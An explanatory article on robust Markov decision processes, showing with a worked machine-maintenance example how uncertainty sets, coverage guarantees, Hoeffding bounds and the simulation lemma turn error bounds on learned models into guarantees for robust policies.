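# Error bounds for learned models and the guarantees of robust policies

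## What are a learned model, an uncertainty set and a robust policy?

A learned model is an estimate, drawn from data, of how an environment responds to actions. Planners in operations research, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward) use such models to decide in advance how to act. Because the data are finite, the model is always somewhat wrong. Robust planning is one way to handle this error. The planner replaces the single best estimate with a set of models that could plausibly be true, and looks for the behaviour that does best in the worst of them. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) lists applications that range from hospital operations and energy systems to the disruption of nuclear weapons projects.

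### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Suppose an operator looks after one machine, which each morning is in one of three *states*: good, worn or broken. A good machine runs, and a broken machine stays broken. When the machine is worn, the operator chooses between two *actions*, running it for another day or servicing it. The operator earns a daily *reward* of 20 for running a good machine, 10 for running a worn one, 2 for servicing and 0 once the machine has broken. The next morning's state is random, and the *transition probabilities* give the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the machine reached that state.

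A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The two simple policies here are "service when worn" and "run on when worn". The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t days away multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Distant rewards therefore count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in ten days adds about 3.5 to the return. Grand-Clément (2026) writes the return as R(π, P) in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes that gives the modern statement of the theory. This notation separates the policy π, which the planner chooses, from the transition probabilities P, which the planner does not choose.

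The operator has to learn P from a logbook. Suppose it records ten services of a worn machine, of which five left the machine good, two left it worn and three broke it. These counts come from an example in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019). The learned model for servicing is the observed frequencies, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The logbook also covers 1,000 days of running a worn machine. The machine was still worn the next morning on 900 of them and broke on the other 100, so the learned model for running it is 0, 0.9 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the operator knows for certain that a good machine stays good with probability 0.8 and otherwise becomes worn.

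The operator is unsure about two different things. One is whether the next service will break the machine, which is a matter of chance that no amount of past data can settle. The other is whether the probability of a break is really 0.3, rather than 0.2 or 0.45. This is a matter of ignorance, and data from a few thousand more services would mostly settle it. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for random events with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. Machine-learning papers often say "aleatoric" and "epistemic" instead. These terms can be confusing because an uncertainty set describes ambiguity, and about half the literature calls it an ambiguity set.

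The return averages over random outcomes but does not account for uncertainty about their probabilities. An operator who treats the observed frequencies as exact will compute a return of 64.3 for servicing a worn machine and 52.6 for continuing to run it, and will service it. That choice is the *nominal policy*, the best policy if the learned model is taken as exact. Control theorists call this approach certainty equivalence. An operator who follows it trusts frequencies estimated from ten services as much as those estimated from a thousand days of running.

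### The uncertainty set and the robust value

To bring the ignorance back in, the planner puts a ball around the learned model. For each state s and action a, the uncertainty set is

𝒫(s,a) = { p : ‖p − p̂(s,a)‖₁ ≤ ψ(s,a) }

Here p̂ is the vector of observed frequencies, p is any other vector of probabilities over the next states, and ψ is the radius. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries, so shifting 0.2 of probability from one outcome to another changes two entries by 0.2 each and gives a distance of 0.4. Other distances give balls of other shapes. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one distribution departs from another, because it matches statistical error more closely than a separate interval for each probability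 does.

Let the radius be 0.4 for servicing and 0.04 for running on, where the operator has a hundred times the data. (These are round numbers for the sake of the sums. A radius that came with a stated confidence, by a formula that turns counts into distances, would be a good deal wider.)

The *robust value* of a policy is its return under the worst model in the set, the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫. The *robust policy* is the policy for which this minimum is highest. Theorists often represent the minimum as the choice of an opponent who picks the model that is worst for the planner, and *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats the problem as a zero-sum game.

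In the definition above, each state-action pair has its own ball, and the opponent picks the worst point of each ball independently of the others. Such a set is called *rectangular*. Rectangularity may make the planner more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, but it avoids a serious computational difficulty. Over sets of arbitrary shape, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient general method and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Grand-Clément proves this by translating another problem, whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once, into a question about the worst-case return of a policy. With a rectangular set, as Ho and colleagues note, some optimal policy always takes one fixed action in each state.

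### One robust update, worked by hand

Planners solve an ordinary MDP by repeating a step known as the Bellman update: they take the current estimate of what each state is worth, and revise it by asking which action gives the best reward today plus discounted worth tomorrow. The robust version inserts a minimum:

(Tv)(s) = maxₐ min { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) : p in 𝒫(s,a) }

The planner scores each action by the worst model in its ball and takes the action with the best score. Suppose the machine is worn, and the current estimates are 100 for a good machine, 50 for a worn one and 0 for a broken one.

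Under the learned model, servicing scores 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 0) = 56. Moving a unit of probability uses the same distance whichever outcomes it moves between, so the opponent reaches the worst model in the ball by moving probability from the most valuable outcome to the least valuable. A radius of 0.4 allows a move of 0.2 from good to broken, which makes the probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Servicing now scores 2 + 0.9 × (30 + 10) = 38. The drop of 18 is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100, the discount factor times half the radius times the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

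Running on scores 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 50) = 50.5 under the learned model. Its ball lets the opponent move only 0.02 of probability. The model gives "good" no probability, so the opponent takes the 0.02 from "worn", the next most valuable outcome, and the score falls to 10 + 0.9 × (0.88 × 50) = 49.6. Servicing scores 56 under the learned model but only 38 in its worst case. The ordinary update would therefore choose servicing, while the robust update chooses running on and records 49.6 as the new value of a worn machine.

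One update is only a step. Grand-Clément proves that each pass over all the states shrinks the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 passes reduce it to a tenth. For a machine that starts out worn, the returns settle at these figures:

| With a worn machine, the operator | Return under the learned model | Worst return in the set |
|---|---|---|
| services it (nominal policy) | 64.3 | 32.9 |
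| runs it on (robust policy) | 52.6 | 48.1 |

The robust policy's value under the learned model is about 12 lower, but its guaranteed minimum is about 15 higher. If the frequencies from the ten services were exactly right, the operator would lose those 12 and gain nothing by choosing the robust policy, but the operator can't know whether they are right.

Nilim and El Ghaoui show that, for a discounted problem with no end date and a set with a separate ball for each pair, the imaginary game has the same value whoever moves first, and whether the opponent must keep to one model or may switch every day. So the 48.1 also holds for a machine whose behaviour changes over time within the ball.

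Robust MDPs predate the papers usually cited for them, and Grand-Clément credits the first paper on them to Satia and Lave, in 1973. Satia and Lave confined the transition probabilities to a given region but, as Iyengar pointed out, did not discuss how to construct it. The modern theory dates from two 2005 papers that independently reached overlapping results. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, introduced uncertainty sets that have a statistical basis and require little extra computation. Iyengar showed that rectangularity, a property he took from economic theory, makes the robust update correct. Wiesemann and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), combined the statistics and the planning. They used the observed history to derive a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then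 found the policy with the best worst case over that region.

### Two meanings of "sample-based"

The phrase "sample-based uncertainty set" has two meanings. It can mean a set built from samples of *data*, like the balls above. The samples are observed transitions that determine the centre and perhaps the radius, and the set contains infinitely many models.

It can also mean a set whose members are sampled *models*. The planner draws, say, ten complete guesses at the transition probabilities and takes the worst. The guesses might come from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over possible models obtained by combining prior beliefs with data. If the operator began with no preference among the possible probabilities for servicing, the ten services would give a posterior centred on roughly 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31, and the draws would fall around that point. Nilim and El Ghaoui mention this option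 in a closing remark, noting that planning with a list of K "scenarios" for each state-action pair takes about K times as long as usual, which is attractive while K is moderate.

Unlike a ball, a short list of candidate models will almost never contain the true model exactly, so a guarantee for the real environment needs a further argument. A list can also change what a good policy looks like. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads from the starting state to a state with reward 1, the other leads to a state with reward 0, and the process then returns to the start. The two candidate models disagree about which action is the good one. If the policy can depend only on the current state, the best it can do in the worst case is choose between the actions with equal probability every time, for a return of about 2.4 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe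 the result, and take the better action from then on, for a return of about 4.3. Memory helps because the list links the two actions, so one observation identifies the model. With a separate ball for every state-action pair, memory brings no such gain.

Some methods use both kinds of sample. Petrik and Russell draw many models from a posterior, but only to measure how large a ball must be to contain nearly all of them. The planner then uses the ball.

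### Two purposes of a set

So far the set has represented what the operator doesn't know about a fixed environment. Planners also use sets, with the same formulas, to prepare for an environment that will change. If a new service crew arrives next month, for example, the operator can't learn from the old logbook how much worse the new crew might be, so somebody has to decide how much deterioration to prepare for. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) takes this approach. It starts from a nominal model, which may be a factory-set approximation or a simulator, and lets the environment's transitions and rewards deviate from that model, each within its own "robustness budget".

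If the ball is meant to cover estimation error, its radius must be computed from the data, and it shrinks as more data is collected. The designer chooses the radius when the ball is meant to cover change, and further observations of the environment as it was before the change don't affect it. A radius computed from data can come with a probability that the ball contains the true model. A radius chosen by the designer supports only a conditional guarantee that the policy will earn at least a certain amount *if* the environment stays within the ball. To cover both estimation error and change, a planner can add the two radii, since a model that lies within 0.4 of the estimate and then drifts by at most 0.1 is still within 0.5 of it.

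Papers on robust policies do not always state the purpose of the uncertainty set, so readers need to check how its radius (0.1, for example) was chosen.

### Coverage, δ and the union bound

The key property of an uncertainty set that accounts for estimation error is its *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the true model. Planners usually choose a small acceptable failure probability, δ, and build the set so that coverage is at least 1 − δ. For example, δ = 0.05 gives a confidence level of 95%.

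Petrik and Russell explain that the meaning of the 95% depends on whether the statistics are frequentist or Bayesian. In the frequentist interpretation, the true model is fixed and the data are random. If many operators each filled a logbook from identical machines and built a set by the same method, at least 95 in 100 of the sets would contain the true model, though any particular set either contains it or doesn't. In the Bayesian interpretation, the data are fixed and the true model is random, so there is at least a 95% probability that this particular set contains the true model. That probability is only as reliable as the prior beliefs used to calculate it.

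The machine needs two balls, one for servicing and one for running on, and the set contains the true model only if *both* balls do. The standard tool for limiting the chance that either fails is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at or below 5%, the operator can allow each ball a 2.5% chance of failure. The bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.94%, and if they always occur together, it is 2.5%, half the bound.

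The same reasoning covers problems of any finite size, but the failure probability allowed for each ball shrinks as the number of balls grows. With 100 states and ten actions in each, there are 1,000 balls, so a total failure probability of 5% leaves one in 20,000 for each. Each ball then has to be wider than if it were the only one.

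## Why does a robust policy guarantee nothing without a bound on the model's error?

The 48.1 that the operator computed for running on a worn machine is a lower bound on the real return only if the true model belongs to the set. The proof that this condition is sufficient is short.

### The guarantee in two lines

Write P* for the true model.

1. If P* is in 𝒫, then min { R(π, P) : P in 𝒫 } ≤ R(π, P*) for every policy π, because the minimum over a set is never more than the value at one of its members.
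2. Coverage is at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability the inequality holds for every policy, including whichever one the planner picks.

Grand-Clément sets this as an exercise for students, and Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) give the same argument for costs in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The argument doesn't require rectangularity or a particular distance. Those choices affect how easily a planner can compute the minimum and how low it is, but the only statistical step is proving coverage. *Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2022) shows that a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average of observations is likely to stray from the true mean, is sufficient for that step.

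Coverage depends only on the set and the environment, so the operator can compare any number of policies against one set without increasing the 5% chance that the set misses the true environment. Petrik and Russell call an estimate "safe" if it is at or below a policy's true return with probability 1 − δ. They point out that even a low estimate is useful, since it may lead the people in charge to collect more data or keep their current policy.

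The same reasoning works for comparisons between policies. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) explicitly assume that, for each state and action, a known error function bounds the distance between the learned and true probabilities. They then look for the policy whose advantage over the existing one is largest in the worst model. If that worst-case advantage is at least zero, the new policy is no worse in reality. The more usual test compares the new policy's worst case with the old policy's best case, and it can reject a policy that is identical to the old one. With the radii used for the machine, the value of running on ranges from 48.1 to 63.3, so that policy fails the usual test when compared with itself. Petrik and colleagues prove that their better comparison is NP-hard.

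The guarantee no longer holds if the true model lies outside the set. Suppose a service really leaves the machine good with probability 0.3, worn with probability 0.1 and broken with probability 0.6. Ten services would still produce three or fewer breaks about 5% of the time, so the results in the operator's logbook would be unlikely but plausible. These probabilities are 0.6 away from the learned model, which puts them outside the set's radius of 0.4. The operator computed a worst case of 32.9 for servicing, but the true return is 28.9.

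### A margin that somebody chose

A single decision is a simpler example of the problem. A planner must choose between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.7, and a risky one, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky action's expected reward is therefore 0.6. The planner doesn't know the probability of success, but it has seen the risky action succeed in 9 of 10 trials.

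Suppose the planner allows for error by subtracting 0.1 from its estimate. The uncertainty set then contains every success probability from 0.8 to 1. Its worst case, 0.8, beats 0.7, so the planner takes the risky action with a "guaranteed" 0.8 and receives 0.6 on average. The planner did choose the best worst case, as robust planning requires, but 0.8 is only the worst of the probabilities it decided to consider. It chose 0.1 without considering how often an estimate from ten trials would still be too high after the subtraction. This happens about 17% of the time when the true probability is 0.6, and about 38% of the time when it is just under 0.7.

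Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin with a stated failure probability. In the one-sided form given by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, if n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true mean ≥ observed mean − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For ten trials and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 20), or 0.39. The risky action now has a robust value of 0.51, so the planner takes the safe action and gets 0.7. The inequality holds for any true probability, so the planner can use it without knowing that probability.

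Caution can also be a mistake. If the risky action really succeeds nine times in ten, the planner loses 0.2 on every decision by avoiding it. More data would fix this, because after 38 trials at the same success rate the margin drops below 0.2 and the planner switches to the risky action.

### Selection and the optimizer's curse

An action with a true success probability of 0.6 has only a 4.6% chance of succeeding nine or more times in ten trials. Such a record becomes likely when the planner has many actions to choose from. If there are 50 risky actions with this success probability, each with its own ten independent trials, the chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times is 1 − (1 − 0.046)⁵⁰, or about 91%. The best observed success rate among the 50 is 0.92 on average. A planner with the 0.1 margin will therefore nearly always find a risky action that appears to beat 0.7, and taking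 it will lower the true success probability by 0.1.

Selection also undermines the Hoeffding margin if the planner sets it for each action separately. An action with a perfect record in ten trials gets a lower bound of 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, slightly above its true value. Any given action has a 0.6% chance of such a record, but there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 50 will have one, and any such action will have the highest bound. The union bound fixes this by allowing each action a failure probability of 0.05/50, which widens the margin to 0.59. All 50 bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

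Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased, because this favours options whose value happened to be overestimated. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 50 options, it averages about 2.25. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but by less than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the error to their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as originally reported.

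Their own remedy is Bayesian and shrinks each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the data. How well it works depends on that expectation. With a uniform prior over success probabilities, an estimate of 0.9 from 9 successes in 10 trials shrinks only to 0.83, and the planner still takes the risky action. A prior centred on 0.6 and given the weight of fifty trials shrinks the estimate to 0.65, and the planner takes the safe action.

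Planning in an MDP is selection on a much larger scale. With 100 states and ten actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies that assign one fixed action to each state, and the nominal policy is the one with the highest estimated return. Estimated returns can also be biased before any selection. The return from running on a worn machine is 10/(1 − 0.9q), where q is the probability that it is still worn the next morning. At the learned value of 0.9, this is 52.6. If the estimate of q were equally likely to be 0.05 too low or 0.05 too high, the computed return would be 42.6 or 69.0, which averages 55.8. In *Bias and variance approximation in value function estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) derived formulas for such biases and checked them on a catalogue company's mailing records.

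Liu and colleagues distinguish *pointwise* from *uniform* bounds. A pointwise bound makes it unlikely that the prediction is too favourable for a decision fixed in advance, while a uniform bound makes it unlikely that any decision exists for which the prediction is too favourable. Only a uniform bound protects a decision that the planner found by searching, and coverage provides such a bound automatically.

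Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model to data, optimised a decision against it and reported the improvement. They found 55, of which 53 measured the improvement with a model of the same family, including 35 that used the same model they had optimised against. Nine papers reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation.

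To see how large the illusion could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in such a way that no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. A published method still reported gains of around 60%, while the published claims for real data run from 22% to 75%. (The real gains need not be illusory. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams concerned produced estimates that do not depend on an outcome model, and these established an improvement.)

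Three of the 53 papers planned against the worst parameters in a ball around the estimate. That protects against noise in the parameters but not against a model of the wrong shape, as another example from Bastani and colleagues shows. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose until the dose reaches 0.99, where the benefit is 1, and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noiseless data with doses spread evenly from 0 to 1. The line is very accurate on average, with a typical error of about 0.06. But it predicts a benefit of 0.995 at a dose of 1, so the optimiser chooses that dose and the patient gets no benefit. A ball sized for sampling noise would not help, because with unlimited data its radius is zero, so it contains only the fitted line and not the true relationship.

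### Coverage is more than a guarantee needs

The proof shows that the robust value is safe if the true model is in the set. Coverage is not necessary, though, because the robust value can also be safe when the true model is outside the set.

The guarantee can still hold when the true model is outside the ball if the error is favourable. Suppose a service really leaves the machine good with probability 0.8, worn with 0.1 and broken with 0.1. The true model is again 0.6 away from the estimate and outside the ball, but the operator who services the machine earns far more than the computed worst case. The guarantee can also hold if the error concerns an action that the policy never takes. The 48.1 guaranteed for running on does not depend on what servicing does, so it would hold even if the ball for servicing were badly wrong.

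Petrik and Russell turn this into a precise condition. A policy's robust values v̂, one for each state, are safe if, in every state, the lowest expected v̂ of the next state within the ball is no higher than the expected v̂ under the true probabilities. This condition constrains one weighted average in each state, for the chosen action only, whereas coverage constrains the whole vector of probabilities for every action. It therefore permits smaller sets that are not confidence regions.

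*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works directly with estimates of a policy's return. It studies estimates for which the probability that the true return falls below the estimate shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, and proves that a robust estimate is the least conservative one that achieves a given rate. The rate applies to each fixed policy, so a planner who has searched over policies still has to account for selection bias.

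Some robust methods do not guarantee that results will be at least as good as predicted. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, which plans for the worst probability distribution in a set, usually reduces the shortfall but does not remove it. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) found this again in tests that included the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. Results were still worse than predicted on average, although the gap shrank when the set could vary with the decision.

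A guarantee requires a probability statement about the true return of the planner's final policy. That statement usually comes from a bound on the model's error, but it can also be obtained without a model, so the heading of this section is slightly too strong.

### Certifying the policy itself

The most direct method is to run the policy. Rearranging Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent trials needed for a margin m:

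n = ln(1/δ) / 2m²

For δ = 0.05 and m = 0.05 this is 599, so about 600 trials bound the mean return of one fixed policy from below to within 0.05, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound does not depend on the number of states or on whether the Markov assumption is true. The machine's returns can lie between 0 and 200, so a margin of 0.05 on the scaled return is 10 in the original units. Reducing that margin to 1 would take about 60,000 trials, each lasting the working life of a machine.

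The policy must be fixed before the trials begin, or selection bias returns. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that testing two policies on the same data and accepting whichever passes can raise the error rate from δ to 2δ. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find a single candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Repeating the procedure also increases the risk. The paper gave 2δ as the limit on the error rate over k rounds, but Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 1 after twenty rounds and so guarantees nothing.

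*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* describes how to estimate a new policy's return from an old policy's records when nobody can try the new one. The return of each logged sequence of states and actions is multiplied by the probability of those actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases and cancel, so the calculation does not involve the unknown model. The weighted returns average out to the new policy's true return, provided the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take.

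The difficulty is that the weights multiply. Suppose the old policy serviced a worn machine with probability one half and the new one always does. A record with 20 worn mornings, all followed by a service, gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and a record with even one exception gets zero. On a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine must get a car up a hill, Thomas and colleagues calculated that a weighted return over 20 steps could reach about 10⁹·⁴. The largest in 100,000 sequences was 316, and the average was 0.191. They compared four lower bounds computed from these data at 95% confidence:

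| Method | Lower bound on a return between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
| The new method of Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |

The new method caps each weighted return at a ceiling, which was around 100 for these data. Capping cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original mean. The method uses a twentieth of the data to set the ceiling and the rest to compute the bound.

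A learned model can still help without risking the guarantee. Bastani and colleagues recommend an estimator that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors observed in held-out data. The estimate is unbiased however wrong the model is, and a bad model only widens the interval. But the analyst must know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and often does not. None of the 53 papers in their survey used data from a randomised trial.

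It also helps to choose a policy whose improvement a later test can confirm. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), the planner weighs a policy's expected improvement against its chance of passing that test. The policy most likely to pass stays close to the one that generated the data and makes small changes where the evidence is strong. The policy with the highest expected outcome can be much harder to confirm, and in some contrived cases a larger sample makes it even harder.

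Direct certification works better than a model bound when the environment has many states or fits no convenient model, and when trials are cheap and failures tolerable, as with a choice of advertisements. It is a poor method where failures do harm. Testing the risky action 600 times would produce about 240 failures, and if each were a broken machine or an injured patient, nobody would run the test. A model bound can draw on data gathered under other policies, and the operator can reuse it. If the price of a service changes, the operator can compute a new plan from the same set of transition probabilities at the same confidence, while a test of the old policy does not certify the new one. Both methods assume that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the data were collected.

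## How is an error bound computed from counts of what happened?

The radii of 0.4 and 0.04 around the operator's two estimates were round numbers. To compute radii with a stated confidence, the operator needs only the counts in the logbook and an inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in a 2003 technical report for Hewlett-Packard Laboratories. Petrik and Russell prove a slightly coarser version more simply, using only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

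### The derivation

Suppose we have n records of the next state after one action is taken in one state. Let p̂ be the observed frequencies of the S possible next states and p their true probabilities.

1. Frequencies and probabilities both sum to 1, so the overestimates exactly balance the underestimates. The L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) counts both, which makes it twice the total overestimate:

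   ‖p̂ − p‖₁ = 2 max { p̂(Q) − p(Q) : Q a subset of the states }

Here p̂(Q) is the fraction of records that ended in Q. The subset of all overestimated states gives the maximum. In the earlier example of a service whose true probability of breaking the machine is 0.6, that subset is "good or worn". Its frequency is 0.7 and its true probability is 0.4, so the distance is 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6.

2. For any fixed subset, each record counts as 1 if it ended in Q and 0 if it did not, so p̂(Q) is an average of n results between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds p(Q) by ψ/2 or more is at most exp(−2n(ψ/2)²), which equals exp(−nψ²/2).

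3. The planner can't tell which states it has overestimated, so it has to guard against every subset. There are 2^S of them, and by the union bound the chance that any one is off by ψ/2 is at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2). (The empty subset and the full set are never wrong, so 2^S − 2 would do.)

4. With A actions in each state there are SA pairs, and a second union bound multiplies the total by SA. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ψ gives the radius:

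   ψ = √( (2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ) )

Each pair has its own n and so its own radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, all SA balls contain the true probabilities at once.

The machine has three states and two state-action pairs with unknown probabilities, so SA becomes 2. At 95% confidence, the radius is 1.07 for servicing, which has ten records, and 0.107 for continuing to run, which has a thousand. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so a ball of radius 1.07 contains a large share of all possible distributions. The guaranteed return from servicing a worn machine falls from 32.9 to 2.3, while the guaranteed return from continuing to run it falls from 48.1 to 42.0. The operator still chooses to keep running the machine, but now has 95% confidence in the guarantee of 42.0.

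### How much data the radius demands

In a larger problem with ten states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the formula is 13.6. The subsets contribute 6.9, the 40 state-action pairs 3.7 and the confidence level 3.0. Raising the confidence level requires little extra data compared with improving accuracy. Cutting δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, widens the radius by only 16%, while halving the radius takes four times the data.

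With 100 records for every pair, the radius is 0.52, and with 1,000 it is 0.165. A radius of 0.1 requires 2,724 records per pair, or about 109,000 in all. That total applies when the planner can sample any pair at will, as with a simulator. In a real system, some pairs come up rarely. If a pair occurs once in a thousand steps, collecting its 2,724 records takes about 2.7 million steps.

The number of subsets doubles with every added state, so the logarithm grows in proportion to S. With 1,000 states instead of ten, a radius of 0.1 requires about 141,000 records per pair, or about 560 million in all. Much of this data is needed because the estimate must be accurate for every subset. *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) avoids the 2^S factor by bounding the error in the values directly.

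*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates the original 2003 inequality, which is also somewhat sharper when one outcome dominates. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius shrinks by 15%. But the improvement depends on the true probabilities, so a planner can use it only with some outside knowledge of them.

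### From an error in the model to an error in the return

An L1 error of 0.1 means little until it is expressed in units of reward. The standard conversion is the *simulation lemma*, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and that the learned probabilities are within ε of the true ones in every state. Then for any fixed policy

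|return in the learned model − true return| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

As in the robust update worked by hand earlier, one step's error changes the value by at most γ times half the L1 error times the gap between the best and worst states. Here that product is γ × ε/2 × 1/(1 − γ). The same error can occur again on the next step, discounted by γ, and on the step after that, discounted by γ². The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … gives a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the rewards are also uncertain, by up to ε_R each, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

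For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. At γ = 0.99, it is 495 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it gives no information.

Lobel and Parr explain why the lemma breaks down. Its proof allows the model to misplace a fresh ε/2 of the probability at every step. With ε = 0.1 that adds up to all of the probability after 20 steps, and the sum keeps growing after that. In fact the model can misplace only probability that it has not already misplaced, so after t steps the true and learned distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. After 20 steps that is 36%. Adding up the reward that could be at stake outside the overlap gives, when the rewards are known,

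1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

The table applies both formulas to the problem with ten states and four actions.

| Records per pair | L1 radius | Lemma, γ = 0.9 (maximum return 10) | Lobel and Parr, γ = 0.9 | Lemma, γ = 0.99 (maximum return 100) | Lobel and Parr, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 2,583 | 96.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.165 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 817 | 89.1 |
| 2,724 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 495 | 83.2 |
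| 272,322 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 49.5 | 33.1 |

The newer bound never exceeds the maximum return, but at γ = 0.99 it is still very large, and it can't be tightened. Lobel and Parr show this with a pair of two-state models. In one, a state gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. In the other, the process leaves that state with probability ε/2 on each step, after which it gives no more reward. With ε = 0.1 the returns are 100 and 16.8, so a gap of 83.2 can actually occur. A small chance of permanent failure on each step acts like a lower γ, and over a long horizon it removes most of the return.

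A bound for fixed policies also limits how much a planner can lose by following the nominal policy. The learned model's value estimate may be too high for the nominal policy and too low for the best one, each by at most the bound, so the loss is at most twice the bound. With 2,724 records per pair and γ = 0.9, this limit is 6.2 out of 10.

The simulation lemma is most useful before any data exist, for deciding how much to collect. Once the data are in, the planner can get a tighter bound by computing the worst case for its own problem. For running on a worn machine, with a radius of 0.107 and rewards of up to 20, the lemma bounds the error at 97 on a return of 52.6. This makes the lower bound on the return negative, although the machine never earns a negative reward. The robust calculation over the same ball gives a lower bound of 42.0, because it uses the machine's actual rewards and transitions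 instead of the worst that any environment could have.

### What has to be true of the records

The formula isn't specific to machines. The same counts give the same radius wherever they come from, so the formula is easy to apply to records that don't satisfy its assumptions.

Hoeffding's inequality requires n independent draws for each state and action. Suppose 1,000 services used parts from 100 deliveries, ten services per delivery, and the parts in each delivery were either all sound or all faulty, so all ten services had the same result. The operator then has only 100 independent results. In the ten-state problem, the correct radius would be 0.52, about three times the radius computed from a count of 1,000.

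The states must also contain everything that affects what happens next. If "worn" covers both lightly worn machines, which break with probability 0.02 a day, and heavily worn ones, which break with probability 0.18, a logbook with equal numbers of each will show a frequency near 0.1, which is wrong for both. More records only shrink the ball around 0.1, and the formula does not reveal this error.

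Sometimes the planner knows what the states are but can't see them. *Data-driven distributionally robust control of partially observable jump linear systems* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2021) studies a system that switches at random between operating modes, where the controller receives only measurements that depend on the mode. The method lists every sequence of modes that could have produced the recent measurements and identifies a transition only where all the candidates agree. If they agree nowhere, it looks further back. This recovers usable counts, but it requires that the designers know how the system behaves in each mode, that the measurements be free of noise, and that the system keep returning to every mode.

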